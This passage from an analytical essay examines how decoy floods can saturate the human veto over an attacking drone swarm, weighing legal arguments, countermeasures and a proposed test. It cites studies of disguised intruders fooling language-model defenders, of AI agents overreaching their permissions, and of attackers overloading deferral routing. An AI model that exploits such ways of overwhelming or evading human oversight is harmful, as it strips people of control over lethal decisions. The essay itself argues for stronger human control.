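The two sides agree on more than it seems. Schmitt and Thurnher claim that an attack can be lawful without good human control, not that a rushed veto provides such control. Sharkey's objection is about who decides on the individual target, and a careful choice of area would not satisfy him.

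### How each argument fares in a flood

A flood of decoys partly supports the critics. If 58 decoys a minute appear with the two real targets, the supervisor can examine at most a tenth of the announcements, and it would be misleading to call the remaining attacks human-controlled because of the veto. But at four decoys a minute, the same person can examine every announcement. Sharkey would reject the weapon in both cases, while the definition in *Losing Humanity* would cover only the first. He objects to the countdown with or without decoys, so he would want a different default in either case.

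Supporters say the problem is what the commander assumed before launch. Suppose that the classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target once in ten missions, and that the supervisor catches nine in ten of the mistakes they review. If the supervisor reviews every target, the swarm wrongly strikes one civilian vehicle per 100 missions. If a flood of decoys means the supervisor can review only 10 percent of targets, it strikes about nine.

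A commander who could lawfully have accepted nine never needed the veto. If only one was acceptable, the mission was lawful only because of the veto, and the flood of decoys has removed that safeguard. The argument for supervised autonomy therefore holds only in the first case. Before launch, it is useful to check whether the attack would still be acceptable if the supervisor vetoed nothing.

The enemy's conduct does not excuse the attacker. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how armies may attack, names decoys among the permitted ruses of war. Hitting a rubber tank wastes a drone but is not generally a violation. The legal risk comes from the ambulance or family car that the swarm strikes while the supervisor is busy with rubber tanks. (An enemy that disguised its own armed vehicles as ambulances would be breaking the law.)

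The same protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A saturated supervisor cannot tell which of the unexamined targets are civilian, but may know that nobody is checking them. Because the duty to suspend concerns a particular target, it is debatable whether this general knowledge triggers it. The duty to verify seems a stronger basis for halting the swarm, since making it wait is usually feasible even though reviewing 12 announcements a minute may not be.

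### Classing a weapon by its design or its performance

Officials classify weapons mostly by their design and intended use. Noah Tan notes in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons could act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because policy restricts how soldiers use them. Such categories are practical because officials can apply them before buying a weapon, and lawyers can review the weapon before anyone has fired it.

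Classifying weapons by performance alone would be awkward because the same swarm would count as supervised before decoys appeared, fully autonomous while they were present, and supervised again once they were gone. The enemy would decide which rules applied, and could in principle turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one by deploying enough inflatable decoy tanks.

Judging human control by a weapon's design alone gives too much weight to the presence of a veto button. A manufacturer can add one to any swarm at little cost, and the swarm then counts on paper as a supervised weapon, whether or not one person can keep up with it. In the United States, this matters most for the exemption from senior review, which depends partly on an operator's supervision.

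The better course is for officials to keep classifying a swarm with a human veto as an autonomous weapon. They would count the veto as a safeguard only up to the rate of announcements at which tests had shown that supervisors still caught mistakes. Above that rate, they would have to judge the weapon as if it had no supervisor. The directive already has most of the wording for this, since it treats decoys as a cause of failure and requires tests against an adapting enemy. The next version could add that the tests must include the supervisor.

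This would not satisfy Sharkey. It also has a practical weakness, because test results cover only the decoys and crews tested, and an enemy will look for something the testers didn't try.

### From defending a base to attacking with a swarm

Supporters of supervised autonomy take their best examples from defence. Some of their reasoning does not apply to an attacking swarm, and not only because a swarm can usually wait.

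In defence, the enemy's attack limits the time available to respond, so a missile that is 40 seconds away leaves the defender 40 seconds. A swarm's veto window is different because the swarm's own side chooses its length. If an army gives its supervisor 30 seconds and then argues that events moved too fast for human approval, the lack of time is partly a result of its own choice.

Location also matters. A ship's defences react to objects approaching it at high speed, which few civilian objects do. Even this filter can fail, as when Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft. An attacking swarm cannot filter targets this way, because it goes to roads and villages where most of what it sees may be civilian and its targets may not be approaching anything.

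The defensive argument applies best to swarms when a target is about to kill someone. If the swarm finds a rocket launcher preparing to fire at a city, a minute's delay may lead to deaths, much as it would on a ship. A government could reasonably want the swarm to attack launchers and hold fire on parked trucks when the operator doesn't respond. But launchers are also among the most useful targets to imitate. Ukraine's wooden HIMARS worked for this reason, and an enemy who knew that a swarm attacked launchers by default would have a strong reason to build more wooden ones.

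## Countermeasures and what each one costs

An army worried about wooden decoy launchers can change what its swarm does when nobody responds to an announced attack, which requires a new setting but no new equipment. It can also reduce the number of announcements, add people to review them, or limit the damage that unreviewed attacks can do. Each measure has a drawback, usually that the swarm attacks fewer real targets, and an enemy can adapt to all of them.

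### Attack, hold or abort

In the running example of two real targets and ten decoys a minute, a swarm that attacks by default strikes five decoys and one real target every minute without review. If the swarm instead aborts when the supervisor doesn't respond, it strikes only the target the supervisor approves, and one real target escapes each minute. The decoys then shield real vehicles by taking up the supervisor's time.

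The abort default can still destroy more real targets over time. With the attack default, the swarm uses up its twenty drones after hitting about six real targets. With the abort default, it hits one a minute and wastes no drones, so it draws level after about six minutes and could hit twenty in twenty minutes if the drones can stay in the air and real targets keep appearing. A swarm with only five minutes of battery left would hit slightly more with the attack default. But if the classifier mistook an ambulance for a target, the swarm would strike it 54 percent of the time with the attack default, and with the abort default only if the supervisor approved the strike by mistake.

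Holding ties up drones. Each minute, six drones start circling over unreviewed targets and one carries out an approved strike, so after just under three minutes the swarm has no drones left to search with. The circling drones are not lost, and one of them may see the seam that shows a tank is inflatable.

An enemy can watch what happens to a few decoys to learn whether the drones attack or abort by default. Scattered decoys use up drones if the default is to attack, but the same decoys are more useful close to the vehicles they protect if the default is to abort.

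*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The rule would rule out countdowns too short for anyone to react to, but five seconds is only half of a ten-second review, and even a much longer minimum would not raise the ceiling on coverage in a sustained flood.

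### Filtering out decoys before the supervisor sees them

A filter is a second program that checks the classifier's detections and discards those it judges false. Suppose it removes 80 percent of the decoys and 5 percent of the real targets. That leaves 2 decoys and 1.9 real targets a minute, or 3.9 announcements against a capacity of 6. The supervisor can now keep up on average, though some windows will still close too soon when announcements arrive close together. Utilisation is 65 percent, just below the 70 percent mark from the missile experiment.

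The filter also raises the share of valid announcements from one in six to about half. In the signal detection model with a d′ of 2, this raises discrimination among reviewed announcements from 54 to 68 percentage points, because the supervisor no longer expects nearly every announcement to be a decoy. The gain may not last, since the filter removes the crudest decoys and leaves the best ones. If those are good enough to lower d′ to 1, discrimination falls to 38 points, which is still better than the 27 points in the unfiltered flood.

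The drawback is that the machine now makes most of the rejections, about eight a minute against the supervisor's two. It discards one real target every ten minutes, and nobody notices. That would be a small loss if the 5 percent figure stayed accurate, but the supervisor cannot tell when it becomes wrong.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyse the same blind spot in a system where a language model answers questions and passes doubtful ones to a queue of human experts. Only an expert's review shows whether an answer was right. If early results make the model look more reliable than it is on one kind of question, the system stops sending those questions to the experts and never receives the evidence that would correct the error. Their algorithm therefore assumes the worst about any kind of answer that has had few reviews, while taking into account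 the length of the experts' queue.

A swarm's filter could similarly send a random tenth of its rejections to the supervisor. The supervisor would then be busy nearly 80 percent of the time but would find a wrongly discarded real target only about once in 100 minutes, and an attack may last only five minutes. Analysts could check the recordings afterwards instead, but that would help only the next mission. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, whereas a supervisor looking at good decoys will sometimes be wrong.

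Writing the filter's rules by hand has its own risks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In the first sample, those who set four rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those whom the software consulted as it went along. Only 16 people in that sample had set rules, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Nobody in the experiment faced a flood, which is when consulting a person each time works worst.

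### How an enemy could respond to a filter

The enemy's simplest response to filtering is to use more decoys. Only one in five gets past the filter to the supervisor, so the enemy needs about 20 a minute, instead of four, to fill the supervisor's time. This fivefold increase is the best argument for filtering. The enemy could instead use better decoys. If the filter caught only 40 percent of them, the supervisor would face 7.9 announcements a minute and fall behind again.

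An enemy could also make real vehicles look like something the filter discards. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested such a disguise in a simulation where language models directed four defenders against intruders. The models saw a picture of each approaching object, which could be an intruder, a bird or a civilian drone. To disguise the intruders, the researchers used pictures of taxidermy bird drones with some mechanical parts still visible. The stronger of two models dropped these intruders from pursuit in 59 to 61 percent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 percent without the disguise. Adding a one-sentence warning to the model's instructions reduced the rate to between 0 and 25 percent.

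The percentages do not apply to a battlefield, because the pictures were reference images, not views from a moving drone. But the kind of error matters for a veto. If a disguise led a swarm's filter to discard 60 percent of real vehicles, only 0.8 real targets and two decoys a minute would reach the supervisor. The screen would show few items and coverage would be 100 percent, but 1.2 real targets a minute would escape, more than with an abort default and no filter. A warning would help only if someone had anticipated the disguise.

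### Telling decoys from real targets

The 80 percent in the example is invented, and published research gives only a rough idea of how well a real filter could work. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) still calls recognizing military vehicles a considerable challenge, because models trained on civilian pictures may do poorly on military ones.

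Experts disagree about whether people or machines are easier to fool. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that a person easily sees through the bold stripes painted on Russian trucks in 2026, but a classifier would need retraining on thousands of pictures, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

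Software and human supervisors may each catch deceptions that the other misses. Software with a thermal camera can detect that a decoy tank has no warm engine, while a person can tell that a striped truck is still a truck. This is a good reason to use both a software filter and a supervisor. However, the supervisor can only reject decoys that the filter lets through, and can't recover a real truck that the filter has discarded, because no one sees it.

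Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put three kinds of camera on a drone. One measures reflected light in 25 narrow bands, which helps distinguish materials. Another measures polarisation, which depends on the surface, and the third records heat. The software runs a separate detector on each image, then compares the results. The system reached a mean average precision of 82.7 percent, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false detections, and took 16 milliseconds per scene.

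The study tested real vehicles under camouflage, so its score does not measure how well the system would recognise a decoy. Camouflage cannot easily suppress all three signals at once, and the same reasoning applies to a decoy, which would have to imitate them all. *Feature Based on Detection of Aviation Decoy Targets* takes a similar approach with radar, combining several features of the echo because its strength alone is often not enough to tell an aircraft from a decoy. The extra cameras add expense and weight, which are hard to justify on a drone that flies once, but a reusable scout could carry them and send its findings to the rest of the swarm.

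Movement is another clue. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studies the opposite deception, in which uncrewed attack boats look like harmless ones. A camera on shore classifies each boat, for example as recreational, and radar measures how it moves. Software flags any boat that moves unusually for its class. To test this, Reifschneider took recorded tracks of ordinary boats approaching ports and replaced the end of each with a simulated attack.

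A check on how quickly a boat closed the distance to the target flagged 94 to 95 percent of boats labelled recreational that headed straight for it at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A check on speed alone flagged 12 percent of them. Using both checks caused false alarms for 4.9 percent of ordinary approaches and 12.3 percent of ordinary approaches by recreational boats.

Reifschneider also worked out how an attacker who knew about the checks could try to avoid them, and the drawbacks of each method. A boat that closed slowly enough to escape notice would need at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles away. The checks usually caught a boat that approached at an angle and turned in at the last mile, but the median warning was half a minute.

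A swarm could make the same kind of comparison by watching whether a supposed tank ever moves, warms up or leaves tracks. The check would take minutes that the swarm may not have, and it would tend to discard real tanks parked with cold engines. An enemy could respond with decoys that move or give off heat, though each would cost more. Many buyers may not need them yet. According to the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition create a demand for "good enough medium-fidelity decoys". UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* points out that even a decoy that an operator suspects can be useful because of the uncertainty it creates.

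### Grouping similar targets

Software can merge several detections into one announcement. This has almost no downside when the detections are duplicate reports of one object. The main danger is that the software merges two neighbouring vehicles into one.

Grouping different objects is riskier. If the swarm presents its 12 objects a minute in groups of three, the supervisor receives four announcements a minute and can review all 12 objects as long as each group takes no more than 15 seconds. Unlike highlighting only some alerts, grouping leaves every object visible. But if only two of the 12 objects are real targets, every group contains at least one decoy. When a group also contains a real target, a supervisor who can only allow or veto the whole group must either waste at least one drone on a decoy or spare a real vehicle.

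The supervisor could instead pick out individual objects within the group, but that takes longer. If reviewing each group takes 30 seconds, grouping saves no time. An enemy can make grouping less useful by mixing decoys with real vehicles, or by using decoys too varied for the software to recognise as similar. Grouping also makes a single mistake more serious, because an ambulance parked between two tanks could be attacked along with them.

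### More supervisors

A second supervisor raises the capacity to 12 announcements a minute, the number in the example. Two supervisors would miss nothing if the announcements arrived at perfectly even intervals, and a third would give them some slack. To handle the 58 decoys in the earlier table, however, the army would need ten supervisors for twenty drones, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a swarm.

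The enemy can also exploit the way the software divides the work. If each supervisor has half of the area, an enemy can put all the decoys in one half and overwhelm one person while the other has little to do. A shared queue avoids this, but supervisors then have to judge targets in places they have not been watching. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) addresses the general problem for chatbots and human staff. Automation reduces the work that reaches people, but a controller still has to decide which queue each person should serve. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that attackers can increase one expert's workload by manipulating the software that assigns cases to experts.

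An army could also have two people check the same target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a version of this for software, in which certain attacks must pass separate legal checks, each belonging to a different officer. Suppose each human reviewer wrongly allows 16 percent of decoys and wrongly vetoes 16 percent of real targets. If their errors are independent and both must approve, they wrongly allow only about 3 percent of decoys but veto 29 percent of real targets. This improves the protection of ambulances but does not increase coverage, because both people spend time on every announcement. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a good decoy will tend to fool both reviewers.

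### Limits on attacks, area and time

Suppose a limit like the one in the UN drafts allows the swarm one unreviewed strike a minute and requires it to abort the rest. The swarm then wastes about 0.8 drones a minute on decoys instead of five, but about 0.8 real targets a minute escape.

A limit on the total number of unreviewed strikes works similarly. If a swarm may make five in a whole mission, the flood in the example uses them up in 50 seconds, on about four decoys and one real target. Every later strike needs approval. The limit doesn't affect what the first five strikes hit, so all of them could land on civilian vehicles. An enemy can also use cheap decoys to exhaust the allowance and then move its real vehicles.

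The software could instead limit announcements to six a minute, so that the supervisor reviews every one. This doubles coverage, the share of announcements reviewed, to 100 percent. But the swarm still detects 12 objects a minute, and if the software picks six at random to announce, one real target a minute escapes on average, as with the abort default. Anyone who judges a swarm by its coverage therefore also needs to know how many detections the software never announced.

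Before any decoy appears, commanders can limit where and when a drone may act alone. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey proposes that they divide the battlefield into cells and set the highest level of autonomy allowed in each. A drone's permissions would then change as it crossed, for example, a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory. The commander loads the map before launch, so the drone can follow it with onboard navigation and a clock even when the enemy jams its link. When the time window for a cell expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode. Because onboard navigation drifts, Carey would not let a drone act alone in a cell if its position were too uncertain. *Law at the Speed of AI* would also have a drone's authority lapse at preset limits if it loses contact. ICRC (2026) would confine autonomous weapons that target objects to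 situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

A map of this kind can reserve the supervisor's attention for dangerous places. If eight of the 12 announcements come from empty land where the swarm may attack without review, the supervisor can review all of the other four. The swarm would strike six or seven decoys a minute in the empty cells, more than the five it struck before, but the supervisor would have time to examine an ambulance in the village properly. This depends on the map being right, and a cell that was empty at dawn may have a family driving through it by noon. An enemy who guesses where the boundaries are can also put its decoys in the permissive cells and keep its vehicles out of them.

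### Switching to consent when announcements pile up

A swarm could let strikes proceed unless vetoed when few announcements are arriving, and require the supervisor's consent when they arrive too fast. The switch has to depend on the arrival rate, because the backlog looks smaller as announcements expire, and a supervisor who clicks through them hastily appears to be coping. The switch also has to apply to countdowns already under way, or the first wave of decoys will still draw strikes.

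Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, made the closest published proposal. It mainly concerns weapons whose sensors or links are failing, but the same reasoning applies to an overloaded supervisor. Oktenli wants a weapon to lose permissions immediately when the evidence for them weakens and regain them slowly. If both changes used the same threshold, an enemy could use short bursts of interference to switch permissions on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". A permission should return only after good evidence has persisted for some time, independent evidence has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. It should also lapse if the target track or the software changes before the attack.

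If a swarm switches to consent at more than six announcements a minute, five decoys in one minute are enough to trigger the switch when there are also two real targets. If the swarm waits for ten quiet minutes before switching back, an enemy can keep it under consent with five decoys every ten minutes. The slow return still does little harm as long as the link works, because only two real targets appear in the quiet minutes and the supervisor has time to approve both.

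If the enemy also jams the link, no approval can arrive and the real vehicles are safe. Oktenli concedes that an enemy might jam continuously to protect its vehicles this way, but answers that giving a drone full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A drone that is not allowed to attack can still track a target, move to a better position or relay data.

Other proposals for adjustable autonomy do not settle which way a swarm should switch. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) call for mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A flood of decoys is both risky and urgent, so these two rules conflict. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of robots, mentions systems in which robots change how much help they give according to the operator's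 workload, and warns that falling back to manual control scales poorly with fleet size. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns rescue swarms, asks who sets the thresholds and whether operators can see and override a change. An override is useful if the trigger misfires, but a supervisor under pressure to hit more targets could use it to restore the attack default during a flood.

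Consent also depends on the supervisor actually looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a stronger kind of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand an action back so that a person can change it or add information before it runs. Requiring the supervisor to mark the gun barrel, as in the earlier comparison with number matching, would serve the same purpose but add a few seconds for each real target.

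### The same minute under different measures

The table applies the measures to one minute of the running example. It assumes evenly spaced arrivals, perfect judgment of everything reviewed and enough drones for every strike. The drones attack if the human does not respond, unless the first column indicates otherwise.

| Measure | Real targets struck | Decoys struck | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
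| None | 2 | 5 | – |
| Abort default, or consent triggered by the flood | 1 | 0 | Caps the damage |
| Filter | 1.9 | 0 | Raises coverage |
| Second supervisor | 2 | 0 | Raises coverage |
| Groups of three, allowed if any target is real | 2 | 1 to 4 | Raises coverage, weakens discrimination |
| One unreviewed strike a minute | 1.2 | 0.8 | Caps the damage |

The filter and the second supervisor perform best in the table because its assumptions favour them. Both stop working once the enemy has enough good decoys, whereas a cap on unreviewed strikes works against any number. A sensible design would therefore combine a filter, which makes flooding expensive, with an abort default or a strict cap for when the filter fails.

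None of the measures in the table directly improves the supervisor's judgment. Supervisors judge more accurately when they have better evidence, such as a heat image, a view from another angle or a second person's independent opinion. A lighter workload probably helps too, because people make fewer mistakes when they are less rushed.

### A test with decoys, deadlines and a halt button

Researchers could test much of this with a simulated swarm and a few dozen trained operators. They could use recorded drone footage for the ordinary traffic, as Reifschneider did with recorded boat tracks, and add targets, decoys and protected vehicles. Two real targets would appear each minute, and each announcement would have a 30-second window.

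| What the researchers vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Decoys per minute | 0, 4, 10 or 22 |
| Decoy quality | Most people recognise it in two seconds, in ten seconds, or hardly ever |
| Default on silence | Attack, hold or abort |

Each participant would work with one default and complete ten 10-minute sessions, one without decoys and one for each combination of rate and quality. The test needs 90 participants, 30 for each of the three defaults. If five ambulances or other protected vehicles appeared at unpredictable moments in each session, every combination would yield 150 chances for a wrongful strike under each default. An error rate of 10 percent would have a margin of about 5 points either way, or somewhat more because one person's mistakes resemble each other. By comparison, the MIT experiment had three people with a veto.

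The researchers would measure coverage by using an eye tracker to record which pictures participants looked at and for how long. Participants would have to answer every announcement they examined, because under an abort default the researchers could not otherwise tell a decoy that someone rejected from one that nobody reached. The researchers would calculate discrimination both for the announcements examined and for all announcements. They would separately count strikes on protected vehicles, strikes on decoys, and real targets that escaped.

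Participants would need a button that halts the whole swarm. Without one, the test would exaggerate the danger, because a real supervisor who noticed the flood could stop everything. The researchers would record how long each participant took to press the button and how many strikes happened before that.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar check on people who approve the actions of AI agents. Testers plant materially wrong proposals, see whether reviewers catch them, and block the proposals before they can do harm. An army could likewise plant false announcements in exercises long after the original experiment.

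A fixed schedule of decoys would not be enough. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that testing drone teams against unchanging threats cannot show that the teams are safe, because a capable opponent learns from their behaviour, including their attempts to correct a weakness. This is a position paper without an experiment, but the history of the striped trucks supports its argument.

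In a second stage, another participant would play the enemy, with 60 decoys for each ten-minute session. This player would see which decoys the drones struck and could release the rest at any time. The researchers would compare these sessions with ones in which software released 60 decoys at even intervals, to measure how much an adaptive enemy gains from timing alone. The supervisor's side could then add a filter or a switch to consent, and the enemy would get several more rounds to find a way around it. When testing the switch, the researchers would record every change of mode and what the enemy had done just before it, much as Oktenli suggests plotting a weapon's permissions during an attack.

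Language models could play the enemy in cheaper rehearsals. They controlled the intruders in a simulation by Ullah and colleagues, but the simulation paused while the models made decisions, and a test of a veto has to run without those pauses.

If most supervisors halted the swarm within the first minute, or still caught nearly every ambulance at 22 decoys a minute, the results would count against the hypothesis, and decoys would mainly waste time and drones. If supervisors kept vetoing but did no better than chance, the results would support it, because the veto would exist in name only even with a person at the screen. A smaller trial on a range, with unarmed drones and real inflatable vehicles, would still be needed to measure how often a classifier flags such decoys.
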